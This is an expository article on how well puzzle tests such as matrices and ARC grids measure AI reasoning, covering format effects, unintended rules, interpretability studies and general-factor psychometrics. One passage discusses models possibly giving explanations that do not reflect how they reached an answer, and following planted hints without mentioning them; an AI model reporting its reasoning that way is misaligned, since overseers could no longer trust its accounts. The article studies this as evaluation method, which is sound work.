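Longer reasoning didn't always help models choose among answer options. Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast for the matrices because both models wrote so much that they ran out of space. In a separate comparison of four models, turning reasoning off raised scores on the text puzzles with options. The researchers suspect that the wrong options confuse a model that reasons about them for too long.

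NeuroCognition's search task compares formats more cleanly because the puzzle stays the same. The solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. In the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it had only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information about the boxes. People who could see their earlier moves did almost as well with pictures alone (0.96) as with text added (0.98).

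### Separating seeing from reasoning

A model that fails a picture puzzle may have misread the picture, missed the rule, or both. In 2024, Kian Ahrabian, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues at the University of Southern California tried to find out which by giving 24 models puzzles based on Raven's test. Cohen (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?*, reports that many models still failed when the researchers replaced the pictures with detailed descriptions. Misreading the pictures can't have been those models' only problem.

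*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested only whether models could copy what they saw. It asked three models to write out 15 grids, each with 225 black or white cells. One version of the grids used a dot for a white cell and a # for a black one, and the other used plain squares. Both versions were images.

| Model | Cells right, symbols | Cells right, squares |
|---|---|---|
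| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 67% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 84% | 73% |

The scores for squares are even worse than they look, because about 27% of the cells were black and marking every cell white would have scored about 73%. Yet the models copied the same patterns fairly well when they were made of characters. A model that can't copy a grid is unlikely to find its rule, however well it reasons. Matrix puzzles should be easier to see, though, because they usually contain a few large shapes rather than hundreds of small cells.

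Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tested newer models on 1,391 picture puzzles, some made of abstract shapes and others of everyday objects. Twenty people each solved 30 of the puzzles without a time limit. The table shows the share of right answers on two of the five kinds of puzzle:

| | Matrices, shapes | Matrices, objects | Sequences, shapes | Sequences, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
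| People | 88% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 86% | 28% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 90% | 26% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 correctly continued 82% of the sequences of objects but only 28% of the sequences of shapes, which is close to chance. The shape puzzles may have harder rules, since the researchers matched the two sets by kind rather than puzzle by puzzle, but people found them only slightly harder. A test that used only shapes would have badly underestimated Claude Opus 5's ability to continue a sequence.

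GPT-5.6 did about as well on matrices made of shapes as on those made of objects. With shapes, it got 80% right at high effort and 85% at medium effort, slightly below the average for people with no time limit. Yet Tracking AI gave its picture version an IQ of 136, which is above 99% of the population. The two tests used different puzzles and different people, but even so, it is hard to see both results as the same measurement of how well GPT-5.6 reasons compared with people.

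To separate seeing from reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues picked 209 puzzles with objects that they could describe fully without hinting at the rule. They asked five models to describe each puzzle and then solve it. Another model compared the descriptions with correct ones, and agreed with human judges 93% of the time. The last column below follows from the other published figures:

| Model | Descriptions judged right | Right answers after a right description | Right answers after a wrong description |
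|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 88% | 88% |

The three older models rarely solved a puzzle they had described wrongly, as expected if they couldn't see it properly. All five models also made mistakes on puzzles they had described correctly, and these were probably reasoning mistakes.

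Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the puzzles equally well whether they described them correctly or not, so they must often have used information that their descriptions left out or got wrong. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that reasoning models may work on a puzzle before describing it, so the description may not show what the model saw. For the newest models, a wrong description is therefore poor evidence that bad vision caused a mistake.

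The researchers also gave the three older models correct descriptions along with the pictures. LLaVA-1.6's score on the sequences rose by 42 percentage points, which suggests that it had been unable to see many of them. GPT-4o improved by only 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of puzzle, and still got 10% to 17% wrong.

In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 could crop, enlarge and rotate the pictures with a programming tool. Its score rose from 40% to 92% on rotation puzzles with objects, but only from 35% to 47% on matrices made of shapes. The tool also let o3 do calculations and spend longer on each puzzle, so better vision may explain only part of the gain.

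### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures by test takers who can't take a test in the usual way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to machines the distinction psychologists draw between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know a language perfectly well still make slips when they speak.

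Babies, for example, seem to expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

Firestone draws three rules from research on machine vision for making comparisons fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. A tester could blur an image as the human eye does before a program sees it.
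- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, which looks absurd until one remembers that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who have to choose from such a list often pick the program's label.
- Give each the version of the task that suits it. A rat will work for water and an adult for money, so researchers who study how both learn from rewards shouldn't pay them the same way.

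For matrix puzzles, the second rule would mean giving people the written descriptions that models get. The third might mean giving drawings to people and text to models, which would suit a test of whether a model can find a puzzle's rules at all, but not an IQ score.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. They readily say that a model got the right answer without the ability, but rarely that it has the ability and got the answer wrong. Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can hide an ability:

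- The task may demand something extra. A model may prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied" when it predicts text, but do worse when someone asks which sentence is better English.
- The model may have too little room to work. Many models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can write out the steps.
- Another process inside the model may interfere. A small network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic can still give wrong answers because of examples it memorised earlier.

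They agree with Webb and colleagues that counting letters in a shuffled alphabet is an extra demand. They also accept that a model can have an ability even if it uses a different method from people, as long as the method works generally. Counting features among the answer options doesn't work generally, because it fails when someone balances the options or removes them.

### When to blame the format

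If a tester can always blame a failure on the format, no failure will ever count against a model. So the excuse needs evidence of its own. A tester can fairly blame the format when:

1. The same model succeeds after a change that leaves the reasoning alone. GPT-5 met this condition in the search task, where added text raised its score from 0.63 to 0.99.
2. The extra demand isn't part of what the test measures. Making out a small drawing isn't reasoning, but keeping track of three rules at once is a large part of what makes a matrix puzzle hard.
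3. The model also struggles with the extra demand by itself, as Levental's models did when they only had to copy a grid.

People disagree most about the second condition, as they did in the dispute over the shuffled alphabet, because it depends on what the tester means by reasoning. Someone who counts working out which shapes belong together as reasoning should also count a written description as help with the reasoning.

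If a model still fails after testers have removed the likely obstacles, the failure probably reflects a limit in its ability. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Researchers raised him among people and taught him sign language, in case only his vocal tract had kept him from talking. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about his capacity for language than his inability to speak. GPT-4o's remaining mistakes on puzzles with correct descriptions are similar evidence about its reasoning, but it solved most of those puzzles, so the mistakes show only that its reasoning is unreliable.

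Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, which leaves open how much help those conditions may include. Letting a model write out its steps seems fair, as does giving a person pencil and paper. A tool that rotates the picture is harder to judge, because in a rotation puzzle it performs much of the task being tested. Testers should at least report the help along with the score.

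| Format | What a pass can show | What a failure can show |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with answer options | The model saw enough to find the answer, from the matrix or from the options | Trouble with seeing, reasoning or choosing, without showing which |
| Picture, own answer | The model saw the figures and found a rule that fits | Trouble with seeing, reasoning or producing the answer |
| Description with answer options | The model found the rule among features that someone else had named, or used the options | Trouble with reasoning, if the description is clear and complete |
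| Description, own answer | The model found a rule among features that someone else had named | Trouble with reasoning or with writing the answer in the required form |
| Picture plus a correct description | The model can solve the puzzle when it doesn't depend on its own vision | Trouble with reasoning, since the needed information was there |
| Options without the matrix | The options give the answer away, or the model remembers the puzzle | This model can't find the answer from the options alone |

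## Whether right answers come from the intended rule

Even when a puzzle is new and in a good format, a tester sees only the model's answer. To count a right answer as evidence of reasoning, the tester also has to assume that the model found the rule the puzzle's writer intended.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and replies with its next line. Block thinks such a machine would sound intelligent without being intelligent.

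The example separates two views. The first is that a system reasons if it gives the right answers, including to questions nobody has asked yet. The second, which Block defends and calls psychologism, is that how the system gets them also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument and says that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing.

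Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be far too big. Even a table for grid puzzles alone would be impossible, since a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can take 10^100 forms and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A system that could handle any such grid would have to work out its answers.

But a lookup table for a single test is easy to build, and one for the 35 Mensa puzzles would need only 35 lines. So Block's argument still applies to a fixed set of items, where a score alone can't show how the test taker got the answers. Even a system that does work out its answers may use a rule that matches the intended one only on that test. This should worry people on both sides, since even someone who cares only about answers will want to know whether the system will get new puzzles right.

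### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

One way to check whether a model's right answers come from the intended rule is to ask it what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and meant to be easy for people. The puzzles come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), and Melanie Mitchell co-wrote both papers.

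Each model had to give the output grid and state the rule in words. In the text condition, it received each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number standing for a colour. In the picture condition, it received images of the coloured grids. The human answers came from the earlier study, in which people recruited online saw pictures.

The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or inconsistent with the examples. One person graded each rule and a second checked the grade. When four people independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on an average of about 85% of them.

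The table shows the results for text, with the models allowed to run code. The last four columns divide up the right answers.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
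| People (pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

OpenAI's o3 got slightly more answers right than people did, but about 27% of its right answers came with a rule other than the intended one. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because many people wrote rules that nobody could classify. Excluding the answers with unclear rules raises it to about 9%. If all of those rules were wrong or unintended, which seems unlikely, it would be 26%, close to o3's.

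### A rule that fits by accident

In one puzzle, each input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude gave a different rule: find the least common numbers, then return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. These made-up rows show how both rules can fit:

| | Row | Colour in the middle | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 5 2 5 5 | 2 | 2, the only number that appears once |
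| Second example | 1 4 7 | 4 | 4, the second smallest of three |
| Test | 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6, the only number that appears once |
| Another test | 7 2 4 | 2 | 4, the second smallest of three |

Claude answered the first test correctly, but the second test is needed to identify which rule it used. Claude's rule makes no sense for the puzzle as people see it, because red is not smaller than yellow. The numbers were only labels for the colours, but the model received only the numbers.

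Other unintended rules were less strange. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude picked the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, instead of the one at the bottom of the pile. Covering part of a shape hides some of its cells, so this rule often gives the right answer.

The published figures also show that the models answered correctly far more often when they stated the intended rule than when they stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The rates were about 96% and 55% for o3, 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Some of the difference may arise because hard puzzles lead to both odd rules and wrong answers. But a rule that fits the examples by accident should often fail on a new grid, and the unintended rules led to wrong answers about half the time for o3 and Gemini, and more often for Claude.

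### When the rule is right and the answer wrong

With pictures, accuracy collapsed, but the rules held up better:

| | Right answers | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often got the grid's size wrong or put a shape slightly out of place. For o3, the gap between text and pictures is 46 points when measured by right answers, but only about 17 points when measured by intended rules. So accuracy overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with pictures.

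Models don't give one fixed rule per puzzle in either condition. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. A percentage of unintended rules therefore shows how often a model tends to give them, but is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular puzzle on another run.

### Tests of newer models

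Two follow-ups from 2026 tested whether a newer model that solves a puzzle once can keep using the rule. Neither graded stated rules in the same way, so we don't know how often a current model gets the right answer by an unintended rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. One right answer is therefore poor evidence that the model will get the others right. But the model may have known the rule in some of the other 77%, because a single wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. A solver who always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

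They also trained a small network on the puzzles themselves. It solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and for 58% when given 24. Three examples probably fit many rules, and the network starts with no bias toward the ones people find natural.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked models to use a rule in five ways, on 400 puzzles from the original ARC set:

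1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Say which of five finished pairs of grids follow it.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from an output to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles under the usual scoring. Gemini and Claude had almost the same score, but Gemini passed all five further tasks on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%. On 50 new puzzles, none of the five models in the study passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

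Part of that drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an 85% chance on each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks and in 20.2% of trials with one task repeated five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a few seem to come from having to use the rule in a new way. The study also has no human results on the five tasks, and people who can complete a pattern may well miss a mistake in someone else's.

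Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle's rule but got another task on the same puzzle wrong. In about four out of five such cases, its answer contradicted its own program. A wrong answer will almost always contradict a correct program, but the contradiction still rules out the explanation that the model was consistently following some other sensible rule.

### What wrong answers can reveal

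A right answer usually fits several rules, but a wrong one can show which mistake the solver made. Suppose the task is to paint the least common shape red, and a solver paints the shape furthest to the right. If the least common shape was furthest to the right in the first two examples but not in the third, the solver has probably accepted a rule that fits only the first two.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for such rules in thousands of wrong answers to ARC puzzles, including the one about the red shape. They started from a program for the intended rule and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced the exact wrong grid the person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of people's wrong answers and for 51% to 63% of those from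 two open reasoning models.

People and models made similar mistakes, and both tended to use rules simpler than the intended one. Among the human errors that the method could reproduce, about 21% came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. On a smaller set of puzzles that both people and models got wrong, that share was 20% for the weakest setting of the models and 40% for the strongest. The most common error in both groups was to choose the right kind of operation but base it on the wrong feature, as with the shape on the right.

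A few of the answers marked wrong were arguably not wrong. For 1.7% of the human errors that the method reproduced, and about 7% of those from the stronger model, the changed program fitted every example and differed from the answer key only on the test.

Models brought in arithmetic, such as doubling a number, more often than people did, while people more often skipped a step of drawing or colouring. A statistical classifier could tell the weaker models' errors from people's fairly well, but it did little better than chance on errors from the two model settings that were more accurate than people.

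These programs are only possible explanations of the errors. Several programs often produced the same wrong grid, and the search covered only small variations on the intended rule. The other half of the errors may include careless slips and rules nobody would guess. But the results make it hard to argue that a model's mistakes show it isn't reasoning without saying the same about people.

### Whether a model's explanation can be trusted

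All the evidence from stated rules depends on the models accurately reporting the rules they used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model produced with it, even if the grid was wrong. It did in 92% to 98% of cases, so the models rarely stated one rule and applied another.

Such a match doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. A model could find the answer some other way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules were also part of the final answer, not the longer working that a reasoning model writes first.

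The working a model writes while solving a puzzle is better evidence of the rule it used in one respect, because writing it can help the model find the answer, as it did for GPT-4 with the shuffled alphabets. But it may still leave out something important, as Claude Opus 5's and GPT-5.6's descriptions of picture puzzles apparently did.

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its written working by changing one line, such as replacing "the arrow turns 120 degrees" with "the arrow turns 90 degrees", and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that line. A tester can also plant a hint, for example by always putting the right answer first, and see whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it.

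Psychologists also have to work out whether a person's right answers came from the intended rule. Carpenter and colleagues could check what students said against their eye movements. Researchers can similarly check a model's explanations against its internal computations.

### Evidence from inside models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a model anyone can download, while it solved very simple puzzles. Each line of a puzzle has three words. In some puzzles the third word repeats the first (ABA), and in others it repeats the second (ABB). The model sees two complete lines and has to finish a third. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

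The researchers concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word's position to another. They found three kinds that seem to work in sequence:

1. Early in the model, some heads compare the words in a line and mark each by its role, as an A or a B, largely ignoring which word it is.
2. In the middle, other heads use the completed lines to predict which role comes next.
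3. Near the end, a third kind finds the word that has this role in the unfinished line.

To test whether the first two kinds really carry roles, they copied internal signals from one puzzle into another. The method works like this, with invented words:

| | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 (ABA) | cup tree cup | lamp fish lamp | door sand | door |
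| Puzzle 2 (ABB) | tree cup cup | fish lamp lamp | sand door | door |

The completed lines end in the same words in both puzzles, and the right answer to both is "door". If the signals stood only for words, copying them from puzzle 2 into puzzle 1 should change nothing. Instead, the copied signals pushed the model towards "sand", the answer the ABB rule gives in puzzle 1, so they must have carried some information about the rule.

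The researchers also switched off the heads that had mattered most in the copying test. As they did, the model's probability for the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off other heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. Tests like these are needed because seeing which words a head attends to is not enough to show that the model relies on that head, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains.

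This is good evidence that a language model can find an abstract pattern and apply it to new words. The marks weren't perfectly abstract, because they kept some trace of the particular words. ABA is also much simpler than matrix puzzles with three rules, so the finding doesn't show how a model solves them.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed that a symbolic mechanism and a shortcut can produce similar test scores. They trained small networks on the same patterns of As and Bs. In some training sets, any word could be an A or a B. In others, every word always had the same role, so a network could do well by remembering which words were As. Both groups of networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test items. But when the researchers swapped the internal signal for A with the one for B, networks trained on words that could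 take either role switched to the other rule's answer in 98% of cases, while those trained on words with fixed roles almost never did.

They then tested networks on words in the opposite roles from training. Networks that had learned only 100 words, each in a fixed role, failed, but networks trained the same way on a much larger vocabulary passed. More varied training generally made the abstract mechanism more likely to develop. The mechanism also appeared in a simpler type of network with no attention heads.

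Evidence from inside the model is more limited for full grid puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles with the same action, such as moving or recolouring shapes, in similar ways, even when the grids look different. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of another puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. But they haven't yet tested whether changing these representations changes the model's answers.

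Outsiders can't run any of these tests on the highest-scoring models. Those models are closed, so researchers can't extract their internal representations, as Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*. Only the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 could check how those models solve a matrix puzzle.

### A shortcut or another good method

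An unintended rule can still take reasoning to find. Nobody told Claude to look for the second smallest of the least common numbers. It found that relation in the examples and applied it to a new case, which is reasoning in the narrow sense. People shown rows of digits might come up with similar rules, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their study shows that the models often missed the idea a puzzle was built on, which doesn't establish that they failed to reason.

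People don't always use the intended rule either. In the puzzle with the clock-hand arrow, they can find the right answer with a list of three positions as well as with a turn of 120 degrees. The two rules would give different results only if a new row started with one o'clock and five o'clock. The turn would then give nine o'clock, and the list would give no answer.

Whether a rule keeps working matters more than whether it is the intended one. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed erasing every magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The graders called this rule unintended because Gemini didn't mention one shape being inside another. But checking for a path to the edge is a valid test of being outside, much like the line-crossing test in Evans's 1964 program. Gemini's version would erase only the rim of a thick magenta shape. A small correction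 would make it a general method, though not one that people use.

Several findings would help to tell a shortcut from a general method:

| Test | A shortcut | A different but general method |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs that break the accidental pattern | The answers follow the pattern and are wrong | The answers stay right |
| Changes to something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stand for colours | The score falls | The score stays about the same |
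| A finished grid with a mistake that keeps the accidental pattern | The model accepts it | The model spots the mistake |
| The model's own wrong answers | They are what the shortcut predicts | They look like slips in carrying out a sound rule |

Beger and colleagues tried the second test on GPT-5.2 by replacing the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as & and #. Its score on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, perhaps because it had trained on puzzles written that way, but most did not. The score may also have fallen because the symbols are harder to read, although the same kind of change hardly affected GPT-4 on Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices.

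An internal test can't replace these. Some of Li and Webb's networks solved new items well before they showed much sign of the abstract mechanism, so a model that lacks a particular mechanism won't necessarily fail on new puzzles.

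## Whether puzzle scores predict other abilities

Few people need a model to solve matrix puzzles, but a company choosing a model to check contracts might look at a puzzle ranking, hoping that the models at the top are also better at contracts. For this purpose, what matters is whether models with higher puzzle scores also tend to do better at other tasks, as people with higher scores do, regardless of whether the models solved the puzzles by reasoning.

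### What a test score predicts in people

In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). On the IQ scale, a correlation of r gives this prediction for a second test:

expected score = 100 + r × (first score − 100)

If r is 0.5, people who score 136 on a matrix test will average 118 on the other test. About two-thirds of them will score between 105 and 131. This prediction is rough, but it is very informative for a test that takes less than half an hour.

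Several tests together predict more than a single test does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which the general factors (g) from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and g strongly predicted people's education, job performance and health. Matrix scores are closely related to g, so even a short matrix test gives some information about these outcomes.

### How to find a general factor

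Suppose, to make up an example, that many people take three tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Matrices | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If a single factor accounts for all three correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Here, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The loading of the matrix test then follows from the table:

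(loading of matrices)² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for vocabulary. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for. The shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. In real data from people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

Researchers can't tell from three tests whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth test, they can check. If mental rotation correlates with matrices at 0.40, its loading with one factor must be 0.5, so it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.35 and with vocabulary at 0.30. If it correlates with arithmetic at 0.60 instead, researchers need a second factor to explain what mental rotation and arithmetic share beyond the first factor.

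The arithmetic works for any set of numbers that rise together, including children's heights, shoe sizes and reading scores, which all increase with age.

### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac did this with language models, using results from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They grouped the results into 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. By both measures, the models' abilities were more closely related than people's are.

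Some of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had more than about 300 items, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck hardly affected the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also all verbal, which makes them more alike than the parts of a full IQ test. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

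A strong general factor means that a model that did better than others on one test usually did better on the rest. That can be just as true of weak models, so it doesn't show that these models were good. On average, they got 49% of the questions right.

The finding is only weak evidence about matrix puzzles, because none of the 12 tests contained any. Ilić and Gignac had to use other tests for fluid reasoning. Two consisted of mathematics problems. In the third, HellaSwag, models choose the most likely continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that is running away. Models' HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with their scores on a reading test, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with their scores on the two mathematics tests. So the three tests probably don't all measure a reasoning ability that a matrix test would also measure.

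The researchers left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to contain new problems, but developers train models on huge amounts of text about law, medicine and mathematics. Correlations among tests of these familiar subjects can't show which one the factor reflects, because a pupil who studied hard for every exam would also do well in all of them. The difference matters for prediction, since achievement should carry over well to tasks like those a model has practised and less well to unfamiliar ones.

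### One factor or several

In an earlier study described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They labelled the factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because factors that correlate with each other can have a general factor above them, as the broad abilities do in the CHC theory of human abilities. The tasks in the 2023 study also correlated at 0.56 on average. The study had more tasks than AI models, so it was too small to settle how many factors there are. Its three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

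Later analyses mostly support a general factor, with some smaller links between similar tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one factor across all the benchmarks it examined, but scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which both include mathematics, are more closely related than that factor explains. After accounting for the general factor, scores on HellaSwag are negatively correlated with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid false statements. A model that is good at picking the most plausible continuation, as HellaSwag requires, may be more likely to repeat a plausible falsehood.

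Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor, in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Their work is the most relevant to puzzles because they compared such benchmarks with their own NeuroCognition tests, which include matrices. Models that scored higher on NeuroCognition also tended to score higher on the standard benchmarks, although the two didn't measure quite the same thing. But the NeuroCognition score also includes the search task with boxes and a card-sorting test, so the matrices may not explain the link.

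Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

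The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Its four models are far too few to show whether a score on one test now predicts less about the rest, perhaps because training models to reason at length improved some abilities much more than others. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Scores near the maximum could also lower the correlations, because when every model gets about 95% on a test, the small remaining differences are mostly luck.

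### Size as a rival explanation

Bigger models that train on more text tend to be better at almost everything, which could by itself produce a general factor.

Suppose that naming capital cities and adding numbers each correlate at 0.7 with a model's size, and that nothing else connects them. Scores on the two tasks will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about as much as two mental tests do in people. To find out how much of a correlation is left without size, researchers can use this formula, where r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with size:

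correlation without size = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the tasks correlated at 0.49, no correlation would remain. A correlation of 0.73, the average among the tests in the study of 591 models, would leave 0.47.

Ilić and Gignac measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, but models of the same size still differed a lot in general ability.

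That doesn't rule out the broader explanation, because two models with 7 billion parameters each can still differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text and in the computing power used to train them. Ilić and Gignac couldn't get this information for enough models.

Controlling for model size can also remove some of the reasoning ability that the puzzles are meant to measure. If larger models really are better at finding relations, size is a cause of their reasoning ability, not an alternative explanation for their scores. Similarly, good nutrition may improve many of a child's abilities at once, and those abilities are still real. The possibility that size explains the correlations does make it harder to infer a shared reasoning ability from them alone. This matters less to the company choosing a model, since a puzzle score that merely reflects size can still predict how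 well the model checks contracts.

Such a prediction can fail, however, because a developer who trains a small model on a million matrix puzzles can raise its puzzle score without making it any better at contracts. As more developers do this, puzzle scores will become worse predictors of other abilities, even if they used to be good ones.

### Separating size from ability

Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford tried to separate the two in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Kearns used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including following a chain of logical deductions, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

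Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its size and compared the prediction with the real score. The differences still correlated at 0.48. By this measure, a model that does unusually well for its size on one task tends to do so on others.

Kearns also built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and the abilities affect the scores. It differs from an ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It includes size, and it replaces the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The curve makes sense because accuracy can't fall much below the level of guessing or rise above 100%. The table shows how the variation that the factors explain was divided between the two largest:

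| Analysis | Largest factor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was a proxy for model size, and suspects the same of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The middle row makes this hard to accept, because the dominant factor had already split up when Kearns changed the curve, and adding size made almost no further difference. The new factors could also correlate with each other, so there may still be a general factor above them.

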